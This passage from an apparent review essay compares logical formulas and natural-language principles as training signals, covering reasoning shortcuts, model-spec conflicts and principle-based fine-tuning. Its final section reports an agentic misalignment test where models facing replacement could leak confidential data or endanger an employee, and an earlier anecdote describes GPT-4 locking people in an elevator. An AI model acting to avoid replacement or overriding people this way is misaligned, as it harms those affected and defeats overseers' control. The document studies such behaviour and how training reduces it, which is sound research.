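where ∧ means "and". The logic is still simple, but someone now has to decide whether "emergency" covers a patient who will run out of insulin on Sunday. The formula also lets staff send the name to anyone during an emergency, including the patient's landlord, so it needs another predicate for the recipient. The exception weakens the training signal too. Seven of the eight assignments now satisfy the rule, so by Richardson and colleagues' measure it carries about 0.2 bits instead of 0.4.

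Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that formal languages lose the differences between "may", "must" and "should", as well as defaults and exceptions. This claim is too strong for logic in general, since logicians have built systems for permissions and for defaults. But semantic loss and logic tensor networks use simpler logics, so developers who train with them have to list the exceptions in advance.

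"Avoid harm" is easy to write as a formula, ¬Harm(m), but the predicate Harm contains the whole rule. To train that predicate, people or a language model would have to label messages as harmful or harmless, which means applying the original sentence. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out that a model could read "minimize harm" as covering only physical harm or as including emotional and reputational harm, and could switch unpredictably between the two. They asked GPT-4 to operate an imaginary elevator under Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting humans come to harm. When a couple asked for the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, the model locked them in the elevator to keep them safe.

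Formulas and sentences can therefore be compared fairly on the invoice number, the payment deadline and the original rule about names, because people can check those predicates the same way for both methods. For "avoid harm", the formula adds almost nothing to the sentence.

### The case for formulas

A formula has only one meaning once its predicates have values. Programs can also search a set of formulas for contradictions. Suppose the hospital keeps its original rule about names and adds that every referral letter contains the patient's name and goes outside: Referral(m) → (Name(m) ∧ External(m)). Both formulas can be true of a message only if it isn't a referral. A solver, a program that searches for satisfying assignments, would find no such assignment with Referral(m) true, so the hospital would learn of the conflict before training. Some systems that pair formulas with language models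 check their whole rule base this way. A program can also check any output against the formula exactly, or a hard output layer can enforce it.

However, these guarantees apply only to the symbols. Like the hospital's mail filter, they depend on detecting the name. *TLA-Verus* describes a similar problem in ordinary software, where a specification's guarantees may not hold for the code meant to implement it.

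Defenders of formulas can reply that a formula separates errors in the detector from errors in the logic. The hospital can measure how often its detector misses a name, and it can review the logic on paper. When a judge gives a wrong score, it is harder to tell whether it misread the message or the principle. This reply works well for Name and less well for Emergency, and it fails for Harm unless people first agree on which messages are harmful.

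### The case for sentences

Vague words let rule-writers postpone decisions until they know the facts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies to AI an argument by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim" hold back people who try to regulate the future. A hospital might not have foreseen that staff would paste messages into an outside translation service. It might also never have decided how much privacy to give up so that a patient who speaks no English gets treated sooner. The formula forbids sending the name regardless. A sentence that gives its reason, such as that patients can lose their jobs when an illness becomes known, lets the model weigh that harm against the delay. Li and colleagues' finding that explanations improved on bare rules fits this argument.

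In Caputo's simplified picture, a judge starts with the rules, then looks at precedents, and turns to values such as justice when several outcomes fit the precedents equally well. Caputo thinks language models are in much the same position. But courts restrain their judges, and He and colleagues object that training on principles has no comparable safeguards. Constitutional AI has no appeals, binding precedents or record of what the drafters meant, and it doesn't explicitly check whether a principle applies to the case. Two judges could read the same principle and produce opposite training labels.

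He et al. borrow two remedies for ambiguous rules from law. The first is to revise a rule until a panel of models disagrees less about it, much as a government agency clarifies a statute. The second is to give the models instructions for interpreting rules, like the canons that courts use. Both made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. But a panel could agree on the wrong reading. If every model interpreted "harm" as physical injury, the training signal would be very consistent but would not count the patient's job loss as harm.

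### Is there a point where formal language wins?

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, argue that natural language should not fully replace formal languages such as programming languages. They think natural language is efficient because it leaves things out, either because the speaker doesn't care about them or because the listener can infer them. They describe a request as a chain,

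Y → T → U → Ŷ,

in which Y is the output a person has in mind, T the task (which determines the outputs the person would accept), U the words of the request and Ŷ what the model produces. Information about Y can be lost at each step but never gained. The specificity of a task, σ, is the least information about Y that the result must carry to be acceptable. It is low for "write a poem" and highest for reproducing a particular image.

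They then compare the length of the two kinds of description in bits. Natural language needs at least σ + Δ, where Δ is the extra bits needed to describe a narrow domain in a general-purpose language. Formal language needs H + R, where H is the information in the complete output and R is the redundancy of the notation. So once σ reaches H + R − Δ, natural language can't be shorter. For example, they calculate that specifying an arbitrary colour image of 250 by 250 pixels would take at least 300,000 characters, about as many as a novel.

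This is convincing at the extreme, since nobody should dictate an image pixel by pixel. But the proof of the threshold is flawed, because it adds all of Δ, the overhead for describing a complete output, to even the vaguest request. If any output is acceptable, σ is 0 and an empty request is enough, yet the formula still requires Δ bits. If H is 100, R is 10 and Δ is 40, the theorem puts the threshold at 70. If the overhead instead grew in proportion to how much the request specified, a natural-language request would take 1.4σ bits, and there would still be a threshold, but at about 79.

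The theorem also has little bearing on rules for training. Wagner and colleagues treat the finished output, such as the code itself, as the formal description, so it has to specify every detail. The hospital's formula leaves nearly everything about a message open and is as short as the sentence. The hospital also writes the rule once and applies it to millions of messages, so avoiding mistakes matters far more than keeping the rule short. Wagner and colleagues' advice to mix formal and natural language, using each for the parts it suits, seems right and doesn't depend on the theorem.

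### Conflicts and gaps in published specs

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for problems in OpenAI's Model Spec by studying how models behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 distinct requests.

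Zhang and colleagues then had three judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against the full Model Spec. In a random sample of scenarios, a majority of the judges found all five answers non-compliant or ambiguous 1.1% of the time, compared with 5.1% in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. When five quite different answers all fail, the spec may leave no acceptable answer. For example, the principle of assuming that users have good intentions often clashed with safety restrictions. The researchers also found gaps in the spec. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused and only some suggested safer alternatives, yet the judges found all the answers equally compliant.

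This evidence is indirect. Models from one company can share a fault unrelated to the document. The researchers also designed the scenarios to be difficult, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The disagreement among the judges matters more for training. One judge found problems in 48.1% of answers and another in 35.5%. The judges' overall agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could therefore get quite different training signals from the same document by changing the judge.

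Xie and colleagues divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour in ordinary language, and grouped related rules with the same level of authority into 32 sets. Claude Opus 5 then searched each set for conflicts. To report one, it had to describe a concrete situation, argue that no response could satisfy both rules, and show that the rest of the document didn't resolve the conflict. Five passes produced 13 candidates, and two reviewers confirmed five of them. In one confirmed conflict, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for automatic processing. One rule requires the model to translate the sentence without comment, but another requires it to point out the error.

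When the same model was allowed to report conflicts without this evidence, it listed 221 candidates, and the reviewers confirmed three. Exceptions, examples or the chain of command resolved most of the others. A solver working only from formulas would probably report many of the same false conflicts unless someone had also formalised all that context.

One of the five confirmed conflicts is doubtful. A parent who has described putting a child at risk writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule allows but doesn't require the model to be polite to avoid worsening concerns about self-image, and the other forbids flattery. An honest answer breaks neither rule, so the case doesn't meet Xie and colleagues' definition of a conflict. The other four look sound, and OpenAI's developers responded positively to the report. The search may well have missed other conflicts.

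### Translating sentences into formulas

Developers can ask a language model to translate a sentence into a formula. Bortolotti and colleagues give the model a description of the rule and a list of predicates with their meanings. The model writes the constraint, preferably as Python code, and can then correct any syntax errors. A program converts the result into a standard logical form and compiles it into a circuit for training.

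A translation can run perfectly and still mean the wrong thing. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore compare the assignments it allows with those the correct formula allows, and combine the two kinds of error into an F1 score. Here are three ways to mistranslate the hospital's original rule, which allows three of the four assignments:

| Mistaken translation | Type of error | Allows the leak? | Forbids harmless outside messages? | F1 |
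|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message with a name may stay inside or go outside | Permissive | yes | no | 0.86 |
| No message goes outside | Strict | no | yes | 0.80 |
| If a message goes outside, it contains a name | Incomparable (both errors) | yes | yes | 0.67 |

The first translation reads "must" as "may" and so rules out nothing, yet it has the highest score.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents based on temporal logic, appears to contain a mismatch of this kind. The sentence requires an agent that has read untrusted content to get confirmation before sending anything. The formula printed beside it has no term for reading and requires only that the agent send nothing before its first confirmation. Taken literally, the formula blocks harmless messages before that confirmation and allows dangerous ones after it.

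*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. Bortolotti and colleagues got better results with simpler logic. Of the eleven models they tested, the strongest on average was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with a mean F1 of 0.79 on their 18 tasks, and 0.98 with the best choice of prompt and output format. It averaged 0.96 on puzzles that other researchers had generated from formulas, but only 0.32 on a varied collection of combinatorial problems. All these models received the predicates ready-made, and for a rule like "avoid harm", choosing the predicates would take most of the effort.

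Networks trained on the formulas performed much better when the descriptions were detailed. With detailed descriptions, gpt-oss-120b wrote exactly the right formula for 16 of the 18 tasks, and networks that used its formulas in a hard output layer had an average F1 within 0.03 of networks using experts' formulas. With looser descriptions, it produced 16 usable formulas, nine of them confirmed correct, and the networks' F1 was 0.12 lower on average.

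Strict and incomparable formulas did the most damage. On a puzzle about patterns of shapes, a formula that allowed only 2% of the valid answers lowered F1 by 0.36. On CIFAR-10, an incomparable formula lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.32. With a hard layer, the network can't give a correct answer that the formula wrongly excludes. Some of the losses have another cause, since F1 on Sudoku also fell by 0.36 with a logically correct formula.

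Permissive formulas did little harm in the hard layer. One for CIFAR-10 allowed about 19 times as many answers as it should have and lowered F1 by 0.07, but a correct formula from the same model lowered it by 0.06. The results were less clear with semantic loss. On the Warcraft maps, two formulas each allowed 1.75 times too many answers, but one raised F1 by 0.07 and the other lowered it by 0.16.

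Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that permissive formulas are less harmful because the network can learn from the labels to avoid the extra answers they allow. A hospital whose staff had often broken the rule could not rely on this, because the network would learn from its records to leak names and a permissive formula would not prevent it.

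## Logical constraints on new data: the problem of wrongly learned concepts

A network can satisfy a logical formula even if it has learned the wrong meanings for the formula's predicates. The mistake may never show on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones it can cancel the main advantage that people expect from logic.

### Why logic should generalise

The expectation is reasonable because a formula that starts "for every message" covers messages nobody has seen yet, whereas a labelled example covers only itself. A formula also rules out many of the patterns a network might otherwise learn from the same labels. Engineers can also reuse its predicates in other formulas. In their survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) count this reuse among the main benefits of combining networks with logic, and they call the learned predicates "concepts".

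A standard test called MNIST-Addition shows how reuse works. The network is given two images of handwritten digits, labeled only with their sum. It reads the digits, and a program adds them. Once the network can read digits, a program that handles carrying can add numbers of any length without further training. But reading errors accumulate. A network that reads 98% of digits correctly will get both digits of a pair right 96% of the time, but all twenty digits in a sum of two ten-digit numbers only 67% of the time.

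*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) tested this with networks trained on pairs in which both digits were even or both were odd. On pairs with one of each, the paper's method read 96% of the digits correctly, enough to get at least about 92% of the unfamiliar sums right. An older method that used the same arithmetic read only 27% correctly. The main difference was that the new method had one labelled image of each digit. The arithmetic was equally valid on the new pairs for both methods, but the older one had not learned which images showed which digits.

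The results of Calanzone and colleagues on new entities, and of De Santis and colleagues on extra rule-following patients, are also encouraging. But in both cases most of the predicates already had a meaning before training on the rules, either from the model's pretraining or from the hospital's records.

### Twenty-seven ways to obey a traffic rule

The survey's main example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may otherwise go:

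(Red ∨ Pedestrian) ↔ Stop,

where ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "exactly when". The network looks at an image from the dashboard camera and predicts Red and Pedestrian, and the formula then gives the decision. The training data include the correct decision for each image, but no labels for red lights or pedestrians.

There are four possible situations. If the road has neither a red light nor a pedestrian, the network must predict neither, because any other prediction would stop the car. In the other three situations (a red light, a pedestrian, or both), the right decision is to stop, and three of the four possible predictions lead to it. So if the network can map each true pair of facts to any predicted pair, 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings get every decision right. The labels and the formula exclude 229 of the 256 possible mappings, but only one of the remaining 27 is intended.

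The other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of predicting the concepts that achieves the best possible score on the training objective but does not match the true concepts. Because the score is already as good as it can be, neither longer training nor more images of the same four situations will help.

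One shortcut is to predict a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never to predict a pedestrian. The car still drives correctly, but when it stops for a pedestrian, it wrongly gives a red light as the reason.

Suppose engineers reuse the two predicates in an ambulance, which in an emergency may drive through red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. With this shortcut, the ambulance drives at the child. Of the 27 mappings, 15 send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one situation, 8 only make it stop needlessly at red lights, and 4 always give the right decision. These counts are not probabilities, since training does not choose among the mappings at random, but nothing in the original task favours the 4 that are always right.

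The shortcut may do no harm in a car that will only follow the first rule. According to the survey, shortcuts don't reduce the accuracy of the decisions or their consistency with the formula. They cause problems when people change the rule, reuse the predicates or rely on the explanation. The hospital could have this problem if it trained on the rule "keep a message inside if it contains a name or a diagnosis", with labels only for where each message should go, and later relaxed the rule for names.

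Without labels, a formula may constrain a network even less. Suppose a network predicts two digits and their sum, and is trained only on the semantic loss of "the first digit plus the second equals the sum". It can classify every image as 0 and predict 0 for every sum. Since 0 + 0 = 0, the formula always holds and the loss is zero. Labels for the sums would rule this out, but not subtler misclassifications of the digits.

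### When a task has shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues (2023) trace shortcuts to the formula, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives a simple way to count the mappings that fit the labels, assuming the training data cover every situation and the network can learn any mapping. A label that fits n combinations of concepts contributes a factor of nⁿ. In the driving example, this gives 3³ × 1¹ = 27. If the label is whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, four combinations fit each answer, so the count is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. The count is 1 only if each label fits exactly one combination, which is true of few useful rules.

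Gaps in the training data create further shortcuts. Suppose a network reads one digit at a time and trains on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and get both sums right. But it would then add 2 and 5 and answer 10 instead of 7. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data removes every shortcut. The first sum forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine how it must read 4, 3 and 2.

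This works only because the network applies the same digit reader to each image separately. A network that processes both images together could swap the two digits without changing the sum. With a shared reader and a full set of pairs, addition has no shortcuts, since two images of the same digit c add up to 2c, which identifies c. Checking whether two bits differ does have a shortcut. The network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still answer correctly, because 0, 0 has the same answer as 1, 1, and 0, 1 has the same answer as 1, 0.

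Separate processing would also solve the driving example. If one detector received images of only traffic lights and another received images of only people, the intended mapping would be the only one left. But something would first have to find the lights and the people in the original image, which is a large part of the original problem.

Adding a reconstruction penalty to the training objective, a common choice, can also help. The penalty trains a second network to recreate the input from the predicted concepts, so the first network has to give different predictions in different situations. This reduces the 27 mappings to 3! × 1! = 6, but the mapping that swaps red lights with pedestrians is still among them.

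### How wrong can the concepts be?

Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that even very accurate decisions do not, in general, limit how wrong the concepts can be. Marconato and colleagues explain in their survey that the theorem depends on how many combinations of concepts a label excludes on average. In the driving example, "go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes one, so the average is two if the labels are equally common. If the average is below its maximum, which is three here, some network has zero loss on the labels and an arbitrarily large loss on the concepts.

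The problem is less severe than "arbitrarily large" suggests, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true concepts, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If we count errors instead, the worst case is a network that gets every label right and every concept wrong. The theorem also shows only that such a network exists, and training might not find it.

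Concept errors can be bounded for networks that read each image separately with the same component. If k images of one digit always have a different label from k images of another, the rate of concept errors is at most proportional to the k-th root of the rate of label errors, once label errors are rare. For pairs of digits, a network that gets 1% of sums wrong could therefore still misread roughly 10% of digits, up to a constant factor. The bound involves a root because it relies on examples in which every image shows the misread digit, and a network that misreads 10% of images misreads both images in a pair only about 1% of the time. The guarantee weakens quickly for longer sequences.

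### Why the wrong concepts come with high confidence

If the training data doesn't determine which concept is correct, the network's probabilities should show that uncertainty. Suppose there is a pedestrian and no red light in front of the car, and nothing in the training data favours "pedestrian only" over "red light only". A well-calibrated network would give each a probability of 0.5.

Most of these systems can't do this because, like semantic loss, they assume that concepts are independent. If Red and Pedestrian each have a probability of 0.5, independence implies a probability of 0.25 that neither is present. The formula therefore gives a 25% chance of driving on, and the loss is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29. Training can remove this loss only by pushing at least one of the two probabilities to 1, so the network becomes certain of a concept whether or not it is the right one.

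The assumption therefore hides the ambiguity. According to the survey, van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that this is a general problem for most ways of reasoning over concepts. One way around it is to train five to ten networks, encourage them to find different shortcuts, and average their predictions. Their predictions will differ for pedestrians and match for green lights. This takes more computation and does not correct any concept, but it shows people which concepts need labels.

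### How often networks learn shortcuts

Shortcuts that are possible in theory might be rare in practice. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested semantic loss, logic tensor networks and DeepProbLog, which calculates the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of the concepts that imply it. They trained each system on MNIST-Addition and the three-bit task, using data that included every combination of concepts, until they had 30 networks that fitted the labels almost perfectly.

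On the three-bit task, every network had learned a shortcut. On addition, 97% of the networks trained with DeepProbLog had learned one, as had 83% of those trained with semantic loss and 100% of the LTNs. When the researchers changed the architecture to process each bit or digit separately, no network learned a shortcut on either task with any of the three methods.

They then turned to tasks where separate processing was not enough. MNIST-EvenOdd is a version of the addition task whose training set has only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. BDD-OIA consists of real driving scenes, with 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and four possible actions. The table gives F1 scores.

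| Task and system | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 0.85 | 0.001 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, semantic loss | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, LTN | 0.98 | 0.003 |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 0.71 | 0.39 |

Guessing digits at random would score about 0.1, so a concept score near zero means the networks had learned a consistent code that was wrong for almost every digit. Anyone who saw only the label scores for semantic loss would think it had nearly solved the task. On BDD-OIA, the network predicted the same combination of concepts for all the different scenes that called for certain actions.

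Few experiments directly measure the accuracy of decisions on new data. Concept accuracy is a reasonable substitute, because a formula's answer for a new combination is reliable only if the concepts were learned correctly. The mixed pairs in the experiment by Galván-López and colleagues come closest to a direct test.

The same researchers also trained networks to tell valid from invalid 4-by-4 Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits. Swapping all the 1s and 2s on a valid board leaves it valid, so a network can't learn which digit is which from boards labelled only as valid or invalid, however many there are. With the older method, the networks identified 32% of the digits correctly, slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing. With the new method and one labelled image per digit, they identified 99%.

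### Labelling the concepts

One remedy is to label some of the concepts as well as the decisions. In the driving example, full labels for one of the three "stop" situations reduce the 27 mappings to 9, labels for two reduce them to 3, and labels for all three leave only the intended mapping. According to the survey, people must label every combination in the worst case. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, as in BDD-OIA, that could mean about two million combinations.

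On BDD-OIA, labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.39 to 0.60, though its action score fell from 0.71 to 0.68. Some labels were poor, especially those relevant to turning left, where the network kept predicting the same concepts whatever the scene.

A less demanding option is to make better use of a few labelled examples. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) does this with prototypes. The network converts each image into a vector, and the prototype for a concept is the average vector of its labelled examples. The probability that a new image shows a concept is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the image's vector and the concept's prototype, so closer concepts are more probable. For example, if an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "4" and 3 from the prototype for "9", and these are the only options, "4" gets a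 probability of 0.88. Logical training still adjusts the vectors, but it can no longer give a concept an arbitrary meaning just because that meaning fits the sums.

They compared this with earlier remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The scores in the table are for concepts. The entropy penalty encourages a network to use all ten digits about equally often.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
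| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction penalty | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| All three together | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Ten labelled images worked as well as all the earlier remedies combined for two of the systems, and far better for semantic loss. The way the network used the images also mattered, since pretraining an ordinary network on the same ten images, plus more than 150 altered copies, gave scores of only 0.39 to 0.55 for these three systems.

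On Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.25 to 0.94. But ordinary pretraining on the labelled images and their copies reached 0.91, so most of the improvement came from the labels.

Prototypes depend on having an example of every concept. With one concept unlabelled on Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell to 0.65, and with two it fell to 0.42. The theory behind the method also assumes that the images of each concept form a separate cluster, which is plausible for digits but doubtful for a concept like "the road is clear". On BDD-OIA, prototypes made from 126 annotated images raised the concept score only from 0.08 to 0.16, still far too low for anyone to trust the system's explanations. The 0.08 baseline is much lower than the one in the earlier table, so the two experiments are not comparable.

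Andolfi and Giunchiglia combine prototypes with the usual logical losses. Galván-López and colleagues replace the logical loss with a stored list of concept combinations that satisfy the formula, and train the network towards those that best match the prototypes. Their method reached similar accuracy and cut the training time per pass through the data by up to half.

### Adding tasks or changing the formula

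Another remedy is to train the same concepts on several tasks at once, which has the same effect as joining the formulas with "and". In one of the 2023 experiments, networks trained on only three pairs of digits had concept scores of about zero when they learned just the sums, between 0.38 and 0.78 when they learned just the products, and at least 0.98 when they learned both. Learning both required a second label for each example, but no labels for the individual digits.

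The second task must be chosen carefully. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues return to the training set with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, and wrongly claim that also training on the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the correct reading. A network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets the same sum and the same product. A third label for whether the first digit is larger would rule out this swap.

Sometimes engineers can strengthen the formula. If the car's network also predicts green lights, they could add a rule that a light is never red and green at once. Reporting a pedestrian as a red light would then break the formula whenever the pedestrian is crossing in front of a green light, as long as the training data include such scenes. Other tasks don't allow this, since engineers can't, for example, change the rules of addition to make digits easier to identify.

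### Checking the formula before training

Engineers can look for shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the meanings of the concepts as unknowns and use a solver to search for solutions other than the intended one.

For example, suppose a network sorts images into four groups, A, B, C and D, which should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data establish only that A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. Even if each group must have a different digit, eight assignments are possible. Labelling B as 1 leaves two, and then labelling A as 0 leaves one. Two labels are therefore enough, and the solver can identify which groups to label.

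Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but the search took less than a second on all eight benchmark tasks in the paper. Two of the tasks had no shortcuts once each concept had to have a different meaning. BDD-OIA had at least 10,000, the limit at which the search stopped. The counts for the driving and shape tasks may be too high for the real training sets, because they are based on only two to eight made-up examples per task.

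They also tested an automatic repair, which finds a shortcut, fixes the meaning of one concept that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats. The arithmetic tasks needed one or two fixes. BDD-OIA needed 21, one for every concept, so the formula did not reduce the number of concepts that needed fixing in that test.

On a second driving task, also with 21 concepts, the repair never succeeded. Takemura and colleagues link this to the difficulty of finding the smallest possible repair, but that can't fully explain it. Each step fixes a new concept, so the procedure they describe should finish within 21 steps, and they allowed 100.

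### Taking concepts from pretrained models

Engineers could also take the concepts from a pretrained model instead of learning them from the decisions. A model that recognises pedestrians could label the training images or supply the predicate directly. It learned to recognise pedestrians from other data, so the ambiguity in the traffic rule does not affect how it classifies them, at least if the model stays fixed.

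The survey warns that using large pretrained models as labellers may add a lot of noise, citing evidence that they can get even basic concepts wrong. Haufe and Stolzenburg's language-model predicates, for instance, did slightly worse than learned ones.

A fixed predicate also can't improve through training on the decisions. The 2023 experiments on BDD-OIA give some idea of how much this can hurt performance, though they used human labels instead of a pretrained model. With the concepts trained on those labels and then frozen, the network scored 0.60 on concepts. Its score on actions was 0.65, lower than the 0.71 for the network that was free to use shortcuts.

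## Written principles in new situations

Demonstrations of good behaviour can fit several rules, just as the labels in the driving example fitted several meanings of "pedestrian". If every example in the hospital's training data shows the assistant refusing to tell a landlord about a tenant's illness, the model could learn to protect privacy, distrust landlords or avoid the subject of illness. These rules lead to different behaviour when the outside billing contractor asks about a patient's invoice.

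Many researchers who train on principles think that stating the reasons behind the examples helps a model learn the intended rule. Bayes' rule shows why this might work. For two candidate rules A and B and a set of demonstrations D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If both rules predict the demonstrations equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the demonstrations leave the odds unchanged. A model that starts out four times as likely to learn "distrust landlords" as "protect privacy" is still four times as likely after 10,000 such examples. The hospital could add examples where the two rules lead to different responses, or it could change the starting odds by explaining what the examples are for. Gradient descent does not literally apply Bayes' rule, so only experiments can show whether explanations have this effect.

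### Early experiments

Two studies from 2023 tested whether models could learn from a written rule what they had trouble learning from examples. In *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) invented an arithmetic operation that adds two numbers and then adds 1. They gave one copy of a 13-billion-parameter model some practice on corrected answers, then put the rule in its prompt. They gave a second copy only the questions and trained it to match the first copy's next-token probabilities and internal activations. The training questions used numbers of up to two digits. On numbers with three or four digits, the second copy did consistently better than a model fine-tuned on questions and correct answers alone.

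Another of their rules told the model to refuse harmful requests disguised as role-play but to answer harmless ones. With 8 training examples, the model that learned from the rule handled 75% of test requests correctly, compared with 65% for the model that learned from examples. With 64 examples, the figures were 82% and 76%.

Showing a model the rule during training did not work. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 8 examples with the rule in the prompt, and it scored 91% when tested with the rule still there. Without the rule, it scored 51%, about the same as before training. The model had learned to use the prompt and had stored very little of the rule. Later methods avoid this problem by deleting the principle from the training prompts.

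In the other study, Kundu and colleagues trained preference models on the principle "do what's best for humanity". Only the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, reliably detected subtle traits such as a wish to keep one's options open, and performance jumped somewhere above 52 billion parameters. The largest model also detected ordinary harmful answers better than a preference model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harm, even though its own training questions were about traits such as seeking power. The general principle therefore transferred to a kind of case outside the training data.

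However, the assistants trained with these preference models may have simply learned to disclaim opinions, rather than to care about humanity. When the researchers asked whether they would say things like "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country", the assistants said no to nearly every statement on nearly every topic. An assistant that disclaims all opinions will also disclaim a desire for power, regardless of what it would do if it could gain power.

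### The same examples with different reasons

The cheese experiment by Li and colleagues is the cleanest test of the hypothesis because it gave two copies of a model the same demonstrations but different reasons for them. Both copies started as Llama 3.1-8B with only pretraining, and the demonstrations expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

The researchers tested the models on subjects that the cheese conversations did not cover. The model whose documents explained the cheese preferences by affordability consistently preferred the more affordable items in art, transport and fashion. The model whose documents explained them by a liking for American things endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both models were trained on the same conversations, so the difference must have come from the documents.

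To test whether the cheese preferences added anything to what the documents taught directly, Li and colleagues trained further models on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese preferences. These models generalised less well than the ones that had both. The demonstrations therefore strengthened whichever value the documents had associated with them, as the hypothesis predicts. But these are simple values, and the test measured what the models said they preferred, which they could say without giving anything up.

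### From conversations to actions

Unlike the first, Li and colleagues' second experiment tested behaviour where something was at stake. It used the agentic misalignment test, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, in which a model handles a company's email and comes across messages indicating that it may soon be replaced. It could prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only single questions and answers, so the model had to apply its principles to a long task with tools, where nobody points out that it could avoid replacement by causing harm.

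The spec for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about being replaced. The table shows how often the models misbehaved, averaged over several scenarios.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
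|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the comparison with deliberative alignment, but it reproduces only the fine-tuning half of that method. The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5 and a smaller one to Qwen3, which had already improved a lot from demonstrations alone.

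Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result with the documents as without them. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer if they had it. But at the largest amounts, Qwen3 did about as well from demonstrations with reasoning alone, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. This is compatible with the hypothesis, because written reasoning also gives the model the reasons an answer is right. It also suggests that a developer with plenty of such demonstrations might gain little from the documents. However, the researchers ran each setting only once, and the test can't show which method is better when both score near zero.

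The email task was also new to the models only in form, since both the task and the spec were about self-preservation. The result shows that principles can transfer from conversation to action on the same subject, but not that a spec about self-preservation would, for example, make a model more honest about its mistakes.

Another limitation is the choice of starting models. Li and colleagues normally add the documents before a model has learned to chat, one of the researchers explained in a discussion of the work. For the agentic test, they used models that had already been trained to chat, because they wanted to know whether the method could repair finished models.

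In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy found that the training made the Qwen3 models worse at GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The original experiment had not measured this effect. Claude had written the demonstrations, and training on another model's text seems to damage a model's abilities. Mixing in unrelated questions with Qwen's own answers recovered most of the loss and kept misbehaviour low. Using Claude's answers to the same questions did not help.

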